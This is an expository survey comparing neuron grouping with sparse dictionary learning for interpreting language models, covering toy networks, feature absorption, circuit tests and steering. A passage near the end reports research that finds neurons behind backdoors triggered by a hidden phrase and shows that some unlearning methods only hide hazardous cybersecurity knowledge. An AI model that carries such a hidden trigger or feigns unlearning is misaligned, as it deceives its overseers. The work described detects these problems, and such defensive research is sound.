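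Both methods also need a random control, such as 16 random neurons from the same layers and 16 latents from transcoders with fixed random decoders. A unit could pass the test and still be impossible to describe, so the descriptions need a separate test on the same prompts.

The result may well depend on the number of units allowed. A latent can combine the effects of many neurons, which should help the dictionary when only a few units are allowed. But enough neurons reproduce the original blocks exactly, while a transcoder still has some error even when every latent is kept. Repeating the test with one unit up to several thousand and comparing the two curves would therefore be better than reporting a single percentage for each method.

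## Two small networks whose concepts are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so it is hard to tell when a group or a latent is wrong. In a network small enough to write down, we can choose the concepts first and then compare them with what each method finds. In the first network below, grouping fails and a dictionary mostly succeeds. In the second, the neurons already match the concepts, and the dictionary's latents match them less well.

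### Six concepts on four neurons

Each of the six concepts switches on a different pair of neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every concept is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and if several are present, their activations add up.

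Neuron 1 is active whenever A, B or C is present, which is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of the time. The other neurons are active equally often. If neurons 1 and 2 were independent, both would be active on 0.0297², or 0.09%, of inputs. But A alone makes both active on 1% of inputs, and B or C together with D or E adds another 0.04%, for a total of 1.04%, almost twelve times the chance level. Over a million inputs, the z-score is about 330.

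The link is real, but all six links between the four neurons are equally strong. The Constant Potts Model puts all four neurons in one group at resolutions below 330 and leaves each neuron by itself at resolutions above 330. No resolution favours the groups of two neurons needed for each concept.

The exact tie is artificial, but breaking it doesn't help much. If A were ten times as common, a suitable resolution would give the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which match A and F. The other four concepts would still have no group.

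A dictionary with six latents can use the six rows of the table as its directions. Of the inputs that contain any concept, 97.5% contain exactly one, so one latent is enough to reconstruct each of them. With directions of length 1, the L1 penalty for such an input is √2, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for a dictionary that uses the four neurons' own axes, so the penalty pushes training toward the concepts.

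A simple encoder can read the concepts from the activations. For A, it takes half the sum of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts half the sum of neurons 3 and 4. This gives 1 when only A is present, 0 for B to E, and −1 for F, which the ReLU turns into 0. The same rule works for the other latents, even when two active concepts share a neuron. For example, A and B together produce the activations (2, 1, 1, 0), and the encoder returns 1 for both and 0 for the rest.

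Dictionary learning fails when the two concepts have no neuron in common. A and F together produce (1, 1, 1, 1), as do B and E, and C and D. All three pairings fit perfectly and have the same penalty, and the simple encoder returns zero for all six latents. No encoder could identify the right pairing, because the activations are identical. The network's later layers can't distinguish the pairings either if they receive input only from these four neurons. About one in 200 of the inputs with at least one concept is ambiguous in this way. If each concept were present on 10% of inputs, it would be about one in 24.

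### Would overlapping groups help?

A method that lets a neuron join several groups could at least represent the right answer, six groups of two. Clustering the links instead of the neurons could too, since each link corresponds to one concept.

But the graph doesn't contain enough information to find this answer. Consider another network with four neurons and five concepts. One concept switches on all four neurons and is present on 1% of inputs. Each neuron also has its own concept, present on 1.99% of inputs. Each neuron is again active on 2.97% of inputs and each pair on 1.04%, so the co-activation graph is the same. But in this network, it is correct to group all four neurons. Any method that uses only the graph must give the same answer for both networks, so it will be wrong about at least one.

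The inputs themselves do distinguish the networks, because all four neurons are active together on 0.03% of inputs in the first network and 1% in the second. In the first network, sorting neuron 1's firings by which other neuron is active gives three kinds of firing, one each for A, B and C. Sorting the other neurons' firings the same way and then grouping the kinds, as NeurFlow does for image classifiers, gives the six pairs.

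In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a related idea, in which a set of units represents the inputs on which all of them are active. Neurons 1 and 2 are both active on every input that contains A, and 96% of the inputs that activate both contain A. Only about a third of the inputs that activate each neuron contain A, so the pair detects A much better than either neuron does by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only on dictionary latents, but their definitions apply equally to neurons.

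So what defeats grouping here is the step from activations to pair counts, and a method could avoid that step without giving up neurons.

### Animals and dogs

In the second network, one neuron is active for all animals and another only for dogs. Animals other than dogs make up 80% of the inputs and have activations (1, 0), while dogs make up the other 20% and have activations (1, 1). Each neuron already corresponds to one concept, so there are no mixed concepts to separate.

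Now train a dictionary with two latents and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no constant vector. Two solutions rebuild every input perfectly:

| Latents | Penalty for other animals | Penalty for dogs | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "animal" (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| "animal" (1, 0) and "animal and dog" (1, 1)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.08 |

The second solution has the lower loss, but its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs because the encoder subtracts the dog neuron's activation from the animal neuron's.

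Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem absorption because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They proved that the penalty falls steadily from the first solution to the second while the reconstruction stays perfect, so there is no barrier to gradient descent on the way to the wrong answer. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the directions, which would make the final average 1.0. The conclusion also holds when the length is fixed at 1, in which case the average is 1.12 halfway between the two solutions.

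Training a TopK dictionary creates the same incentive, even without an L1 penalty. With k = 1, only the second solution can rebuild dogs. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK dictionary trained on 12 artificial concepts.

Someone looking at the inputs that activate the "animal" latent would see cats, horses and birds, and would have no reason to suspect that it doesn't activate on dogs. Switching the latent off would leave the network's behaviour on dogs unchanged, which could suggest that the network doesn't treat dogs as animals. This would be a serious problem if a latent for deception didn't activate on one kind of deception.

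Absorption can occur even if the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. In another of Chanin and colleagues' toy networks, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. When both concepts were present, the general latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1, so the absorption was partial.

### "Short" starts with S

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general concept with known members, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to labelled examples, to predict the letter from the residual stream at the word's position.

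A latent in one dictionary for layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", though the probe and the model both got that word right. Another latent, for variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

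Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the information about the letter passed through the latent for the word.

They then measured how often this happens:

1. For each letter, find the latent or latents that best detect it.
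2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of switching off every other latent on these words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than the rest and its direction points at least slightly along the probe's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number the probe got right.

This measure probably underestimates absorption, since it doesn't count cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents absorb it together. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption.

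### How common it is and what reduces it

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reported an absorption rate of 49% for a BatchTopK dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token. Zhang and colleagues measured 22 to 32% for TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, of which 20 to 40 were active. They averaged over the 26 letters, whereas counting all words together gives 41% for their dictionary with 40 active latents, so the averaging explains part of the difference.

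The rate depends heavily on sparsity. Zhang and colleagues found at most 2.4% in TopK dictionaries with 160 or more active latents, but allowing more active latents has a cost. These are their figures for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents:

| | 40 active | 160 active | 640 active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a letter's words on which only a more specific latent is active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
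| How often the letter's latent is active when a more specific one is | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the words activating the letter's latent that start with the letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |

With 640 active latents, absorption is gone, but the typical "letter" latent now has the polysemanticity that the dictionary was supposed to fix. It responds to at least half the words for each of about nine letters.

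A low absorption rate can also mean that there was nothing to absorb. ReLU dictionaries never exceeded 7.8% in the same tests, but the sparsest ones had no latent that properly represented the letter.

Matryoshka training, which requires the first latents to rebuild the activations by themselves, is the best-tested remedy. In the animal example, suppose the first prefix contains only the "animal" latent. If that latent is inactive on dogs, the squared error is 2 on each dog and averages 0.4 over all inputs. If it is active on dogs, the error is 1 on each dog and averages 0.2. Adding this average error to the loss gives the correct solution a lower total loss than the other, unless λ is above roughly 1.7.

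Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 5% at the sparsity where BatchTopK had 49%. It needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that absorption generally gets worse as dictionaries get wider, with Matryoshka dictionaries the exception.

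This large improvement seems well worth two points of variance, but nested training doesn't guarantee the right latents. *HiPACE* (2026) shows that the first latent lines up with the general concept only under extra assumptions. In the animal example, the single direction that best rebuilds the inputs points about 13 degrees away from "animal", towards "dog". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that nested training also doesn't make separate runs find the same latents.

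*SynthSAEBench* tested dictionaries on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts, many of them arranged in trees, as "dog" falls under "animal". No design recovered the concepts perfectly, but Matryoshka dictionaries likewise had the best latents, even though they reconstructed the data poorly.

### Concepts of the wrong shape

So far every concept has been a single direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied concepts with other shapes. They treated a concept as a cluster of activation vectors and worked out which clusters a latent of each design can pick out.

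A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a cluster only if such a boundary separates that cluster from all the others. Whether a TopK latent is active also depends on the other latents, which allows more complicated regions, but the clusters must differ in angle. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every cluster, so it works best if the clusters all have the same number of dimensions.

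Hindupur and colleagues tested the boundaries on clusters in a plane, some near the origin and some farther out. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries had a latent with an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster, but no latent scored above 0.5 for an inner one, because any latent that was active on an inner cluster was also active on other clusters. TopK dictionaries did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster.

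A second test used five clusters, each with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more latents for the larger clusters.

The researchers also built their own design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation vector is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and adapted to the sizes in the second. This isn't surprising, since they designed SpaDE for these two properties and a round cluster is an ideal target for a method based on distance. SpaDE could fail on concepts that distance doesn't separate, and it can split a cluster into overly specific pieces.

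These tests support the narrower conclusion that a dictionary can miss a concept because of the concept's shape, however long the dictionary is trained. They don't show how often this happens in language models, although some concepts in those models seem to lie on curves. The tests also used only concepts that exclude each other, so they don't show what happens when one concept includes another, as "animal" includes "dog".

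### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues describe both shape and absorption using sets of inputs. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A latent has learned a concept to the extent that the two sets match.

In these terms, a latent splits when several nearly separate sets in a wider dictionary together cover its old set. Absorption happens when a general concept's latent leaves out part of a more specific concept. The animal example fits both descriptions, because "other animals" and "dogs" are separate sets that together cover all animals. We call it splitting if we label the first latent "other animals", and absorption if we label it "animals". A researcher who knew the exact set would choose "other animals", but one working from a few examples would probably choose "animals".

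The sets also show when several latents can succeed where one fails. Roughly, a combination of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if no other inputs lie between the concept's own, with each latent excluding some of the unwanted inputs. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.41, while seven together reached 0.89. This qualifies Hindupur and colleagues' result, though the theory shows only that suitable latents can exist, not that training will find them.

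Zhang and colleagues then examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of that letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter well. Most were too broad and seemed to detect the letter near the start of the token, so the latent for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

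They also found that almost none of the 7,067 absorbing latents had a set contained in the letter latent's set, and concluded that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, not a specific concept inside a general one. The containment test is weak evidence for this. In the animal example, every dog is an animal, yet absorption keeps the "dog" latent's set from being contained in the "animal" latent's set.

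A better reason to accept their conclusion is that about half the tokens that activated the absorbing latents didn't start with the letter. In one dictionary, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and another latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responded to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding", and only 56% of its tokens started with S. Real absorption is therefore messier than the example with dogs, and a list of more specific concepts wouldn't be enough to predict where a latent won't activate.

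Only 19% of the tokens that the letters' latents missed met the criterion for absorption. Some of the others were Indonesian verbs whose first letter the model represents only weakly, so a different dictionary design might not recover them.

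## Comparing both methods on the same model behaviour

Researchers can compare neurons and latents in a real language model by testing both on the same task, but the result depends a lot on which task they choose. Latents were easier to describe than neurons in an early comparison, while neurons have done much better in recent tests of how few units are needed to reproduce a behaviour.

### Which units are easier to describe

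In the summer of 2023, researchers working on early sparse autoencoders applied OpenAI's automated scoring method to Pythia 70M, a very small language model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit from five fragments of text, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on ten others. Five of those ten activated the unit strongly, and the other five were random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

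The researchers scored 40 to 150 units of each kind. In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, the latents of an equally wide dictionary scored higher than neurons and random directions. The latents also scored higher than directions from principal component analysis and from independent component analysis, a method for finding directions whose strengths are statistically independent. The first 30 or so principal components were easy to interpret, but the rest were no easier to interpret than neurons.

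Latents still scored highest without their learned constants. These constants are almost always negative and remove weak activations, which might have given latents an unfair advantage. Adding similar constants to neurons and random directions raised their scores only slightly, if at all.

In the residual stream, latents at first scored no better than single coordinates because the score pooled strongly activating fragments with random ones. Suppose the predictions for four tokens of a strongly activating fragment are 5, 6, 5 and 6, and the real activations are 4, 4, 6 and 6. For a random fragment, the predictions are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the real activations are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The correlation is zero within each fragment but 0.93 over all eight tokens. Some residual coordinates stay high throughout a fragment full of numbers, so the explanation "numbers" gets a good score without predicting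 anything about individual tokens. When the researchers scored the two kinds of fragment separately, latents did better than all the alternatives.

The explanation scores don't take the model's output into account. One latent, which responded to the dollar, pound and euro signs, scored 0.38 because GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the dollar. A better explanation would have raised the score, but even a perfect one wouldn't show whether Pythia uses this latent to predict the next word.

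### Subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and latents by how many of them a model needs to get a behaviour right. They used an existing grammar test in which Llama-3.1-8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The test has four templates:

| Example prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The parents" | are | is |
| "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
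| "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
| "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

Each prompt has a partner in which the subject switches between singular and plural, so the other verb is correct. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them. They gave each unit an attribution score and took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. The same neuron at two different tokens counts as two units.

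The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's raw score (its logit) for the right verb minus its logit for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they set units to their average activations over the dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m(only C intact) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(everything intact) − m(nothing intact))

completeness = (m(all but C intact) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(everything intact) − m(nothing intact))

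with each m averaged over the test prompts. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the normal model and 0.5 with every unit at its average. If it is 3.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If it is 0.85 with only the circuit averaged out, completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. Despite the name, low completeness is good, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0.

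These measures resemble the sufficiency and necessity tests for neuron groups in Llama but are easier to satisfy, because an agreement circuit only has to preserve the margin between two verbs, while a neuron group has to preserve the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

Arora and colleagues built circuits from neurons and from the coordinates of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. They also used SAEs for all of these sites except the neurons. The SAEs were public, and each had 32,768 latents, eight times the 4,096 numbers in the vectors it reconstructed.

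Switching from MLP output coordinates to neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores, which removed most of the gap between the model's own units and SAE latents. A better attribution method removed the rest, and circuits of about 200 neurons then reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

### Why neurons had looked worse

Earlier comparisons used MLP output coordinates as the baseline for dictionaries. A neuron's output vector is generally non-zero in all 4,096 coordinates, so preserving the effect of a single neuron can take thousands of coordinates. This baseline therefore makes the model's own units look much less sparse than they are.

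The attribution method also matters. Most earlier work used integrated gradients. It moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the partner prompt to its value on the original one, computes the gradient of m at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which requires ten backward passes. The result can still be noisy in deep networks.

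Their alternative, RelP, needs one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. The copy keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the prompt. It also fixes part of each neuron's nonlinearity, so that the activation becomes a constant times g times u, the two numbers the neuron reads from the residual stream. RelP halves the gradient of this product, because multiplying each number by its own gradient and adding the results would count the activation twice. For example, if g is 3, u is 2 and the constant is 1, the activation is 6, but the unhalved gradients give 6 for each number, or 12 in total. The copy is used only to choose the units, and the tests use the original model.

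RelP helped neurons more than latents. It slightly improved the circuits for SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve them for SAEs on the residual stream. The tie between neurons and latents therefore depends partly on a method that suits neurons, and latents might do better again with a method designed for them.

However, the SAE circuits benefited from error terms, which neuron circuits don't have. Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of adding a reconstruction error to the circuit as one more unit if its attribution score was high enough. Nobody knows what that unit represents, so a circuit of 200 latents and a few error terms is harder to understand than its size suggests.

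The main result also held without matched pairs of prompts, which matters because most interesting behaviours don't come with them. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient in the simplified model, and circuits made of neurons were again considerably smaller than the alternatives. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were competitive with latents, and a dictionary with 65,000 latents gave circuits of about the same size as one with 16,000.

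### What a grammar test leaves out

Subject-verb agreement is an unusually convenient behaviour to test because setting units to their average activations preserves everything the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply one bit of information, the choice between singular and plural, and 200 neurons is a lot for that task.

Unlike ordinary text, the templates also put the subject at the same position every time, so a neuron that matters at the second word of one prompt probably matters at the second word of the next. Grammatical number is one of the most common distinctions in English, so it would be worth dedicating neurons to it even in a network that stored rarer concepts in superposition. The test therefore provides little evidence about concepts that come up once in a million words, which dictionaries seem best suited to find.

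A faithful circuit can also be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Automated descriptions don't always reveal what a neuron does. One of the most influential neurons in the "secretaries near the cars" circuit has two, one for each sign of its activation. One mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and the other "direct references to objects or concepts". Neither seems related to English grammar, but the text that activates the neuron shows that its negative activations occur on plural subjects such as "they". The neuron would have scored poorly on a test based on the descriptions, although the model depends on it.

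### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 multi-step questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced these steps in a different model with cross-layer transcoders.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had attribution scores above the threshold, after the removal of 12 neurons that are active on everything. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

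| Group | Neurons |
| --- | --- |
| The word "capital" | 6 |
| The word "state" | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and checked the model's answer. Every group except "state" could change the top answer in a way that fitted its label. For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. A single layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

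The six groups match the ones from the transcoder study, which is encouraging for both methods. But the two results aren't fully independent, because Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons by hand and knew the earlier categories. They also left out more than 90% of the neurons above the threshold and chose a different multiplier for each group. The interventions are stronger evidence than the sorting, since a hand-picked group of irrelevant neurons wouldn't make the model name the capital of another state.

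This is a form of neuron grouping that starts from a single prompt. It can find a group that matters for one question and never recurs, which a co-activation graph would miss. But someone has to choose the question first, and Arora and colleagues say better ways of clustering the neurons in a circuit are still needed.

### Latents that copy neurons

One reason why transcoders and neurons give similar circuits may be that many latents are nearly identical to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its reading direction and its output direction both had a cosine similarity of more than about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (A strongly active gated neuron responds roughly to the sum of its two reading vectors when its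 activation is positive and to their difference when it is negative, so each neuron counts as two units.)

In the later layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, copies made up 6% of the latents but 58% of latent activations. In the largest model, they made up 37% of the latents and 83% of the activations. Copies were much rarer in early layers.

Latents that copy neurons are also the most reproducible part of a transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of about 32,000 latents from different random seeds, 9,800 latents had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were copies. This partly explains why some latents reappear in every run and others don't, since the network's neurons are the same each time.

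They also tested how well each kind of unit can replace an MLP block. For the neurons, they kept only the most active ones on each token. This alone reconstructed the block's output less accurately than the average vector did. After they trained one linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. The reconstruction was still much worse than a transcoder's, so a good part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

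The linear map complicates the comparison because the neuron-based method now involves training. The map was also trained directly on the KL divergence, while standard transcoders are trained only on reconstruction. A transcoder with the same correction might do better too.

Latents were clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the best single unit for detecting each one. The text that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and for almost none of the neurons. The neurons' average AUC of 0.988 is misleading because the phrases are rare, the same problem as in the detection test for neuron descriptions. If a phrase occurs in one passage out of 10,000, about 120 passages without it will rank above a typical passage that contains it.

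This is consistent with a dense model having too few neurons to give each common phrase its own. In a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model, which has many more neurons, the share of phrases with a matching neuron rose to 20.1%.

Neurons also scored lower than latents on interpretability when the test included weaker activations. Their strongest activations were about as coherent as those of latents. A latent that copies a neuron is active only about a third as often as the neuron, so the transcoder seems to keep the neuron's main use and drop much of the rest.

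### Addition with 28 neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a group of neurons by starting from a hypothesis about the computation. They asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, where moving six steps would be a natural way to reach the answer.

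To show this, they looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one variable, such as the starting month. They trained the directions so that replacing only that part of the stream with its value from another prompt changes the answer in the predicted way. For example, putting October from another prompt into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, this replacement worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the block, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, presumably because the block had already combined the two inputs.

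Next they moved the result between tasks. Replacing the output part of a months prompt with the one from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers months questions. Moving the result from a months prompt to an addition prompt made the model produce the sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. When the model got a months question wrong, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it.

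The model represents the sum as positions on several dials with different periods. On a dial with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same position, and on a dial with period 2, all even numbers do. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors line up with these representations. The neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each period, and the model uses them for ordinary addition and for problems about months, weekdays and hours.

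Shilov and colleagues tested whether their attribution score, which takes much less computation, would have found the same neurons. For each task, they averaged the scores over 256 prompts and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty random neurons from the layer would include an average of only 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons, so the score clearly finds neurons in the mechanism, though it misses many of them for plain addition.

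Finding the 28 neurons is easier than sorting them into clusters. All of them are useful for sums and presumably less useful for other text, so a graph based on influence over general text would tend to link them into one addition group. Separating the cluster with period 2 from the one with period 10 requires prompts where only the sum varies.

The months example also shows how a tidy representation can mislead researchers about which algorithm the model uses. The model does represent the months in a circle, and a dictionary trained on the right token could well find it, but the model doesn't use that circle for the addition in layer 18.

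### Whether circuits recur

A circuit explains a task better if roughly the same units matter on each example and those units don't matter equally for every other task. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. Their neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, because the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of each example's list.

Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks had the opposite problem. With one attribution method, recurring units made up a median of 88.6% of each example's list, but these circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did, because all the circuits contained mostly the same MLP blocks.

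The 4% figure conflicts less than it seems to with the 200 neurons for agreement. Each list contains a tenth of the model's neurons, or 23,000 to 35,000, and 4% of that is roughly a thousand. Many of the other neurons on each list may have small effects that appear in some examples and not others. However, shorter lists didn't make neurons nearly as consistent as heads and blocks. The agreement prompts are also far more alike than, for example, the 1,000 science exam questions in one of Li and Subramani's tasks.

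They have preliminary evidence that circuits of latents don't combine the two properties either. If that holds up, low consistency isn't a reason to prefer dictionaries. It may come from the tasks, since two science questions need different knowledge and it would be surprising if the model used all the same concepts for both.

### When one latent changes the next layer

Circuits of latents have their own problem. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied how switching off a latent in one layer affects the latents in the next. Attribution graphs predict these effects from gradients, assuming that the same latents stay active.

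In a TopK dictionary, that assumption often fails. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have encoder values of 6.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so only the first two are active. Switching off an earlier latent lowers the second value by 0.2. The graph predicts that the second latent's activation falls from 3.0 to 2.8. But 2.8 is below 2.9, so the second latent drops to zero and the third becomes active at 2.9.

Li tested five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models. Switching off one latent changed the set of active latents in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When that happened, the latents that entered or left the set accounted for most of the total change in activations. On one pair, the graph's typical error was 74% of the size of the true change. Li's alternative, which applies the TopK rule again after adding the predicted changes, cut the error to 12%.

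The more accurate graph was worse at predicting the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. When Li converted the predicted latents back into activation vectors, the latents that switched on or off produced a larger change than the one in the model. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the dictionary's cutoff, not from the network. In ReLU dictionaries, latents don't jump in value when they switch on or off, and in the one pair Li tested, such latents accounted for only 5% of the change.

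A neuron's activation also changes smoothly, so neuron circuits avoid the problem unless someone applies a top-k rule to them. But such rules are common for neurons too, including in the co-activation graph for Llama. It would be worth checking how often small interventions change which neurons make the top five in that graph.

### Detection and steering

For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether a unit is part of the model's real computation. Detecting harmful text only requires a signal that goes up when the text is harmful, and steering a model only requires a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to the residual stream.

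Dictionaries have been disappointing for both classification and steering. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that SAEs didn't beat ordinary logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tried neurons on such tasks, the neurons did at least as well as the latents for each of eight transcoders. For steering, Arora and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Arora and Wu helped create, on which even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

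These results make sense because logistic regression uses labelled examples to find the direction that best separates the two classes, while dictionary learning fixes its directions before anyone has specified the task. With enough labels, there is little reason to restrict the classifier to a few latents or neurons. The case for using either is stronger when nobody has labels for the behaviour yet.

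Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in that situation, choosing them with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They used the neurons' activations for detection and their output vectors for steering. At detection, the neurons beat keyword search but usually not trained classifiers. At steering, they roughly matched trained methods.

Neurons are also easier to track than dictionary latents when a model changes. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights but keeps the same set of neurons, so each neuron can be compared with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had acquired a hidden behaviour through other training, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, and used the differences to find the neurons behind it. A dictionary trained on the original model may not fit the new one, and if researchers train another, they have to match its latents with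 the old ones.

They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how they did so.

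## Grouping the units of a dictionary by co-activation

Researchers can also combine the two methods by training a dictionary and then grouping its latents instead of the network's neurons. This is useful when the dictionary has spread one concept over several latents, which can happen through splitting, as with the three latents for base64, or because the concept doesn't lie along a single direction.

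If a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1, as the days of the week roughly do in several language models, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point on the circle. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them, each with an activation of 0.71, so the L1 penalty is 1.41λ. A fifth latent pointing straight at it would need an activation of only 1, for a penalty of λ. Averaged over the circle, the penalty is 1.27λ with four latents and 1.05λ with eight evenly spaced ones, although both sets rebuild the circle perfectly. Training therefore favours more latents, each covering a shorter stretch of the circle. Someone who examines only the latent for Thursday may not realise that it belongs with the one for Friday.

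### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such concepts by grouping latents with similar directions, rather than by co-activation. They reasoned that if a dictionary places many latents around a circle, neighbouring latents will have high cosine similarity.

The researchers sorted about 25,000 latents in GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups using spectral clustering, which turns a table of similarities into coordinates and then groups items that lie close together. This was difficult for their Mistral 7B dictionaries, which had 65,536 latents each, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a group. They then rebuilt activations from one group's latents at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2,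 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral.

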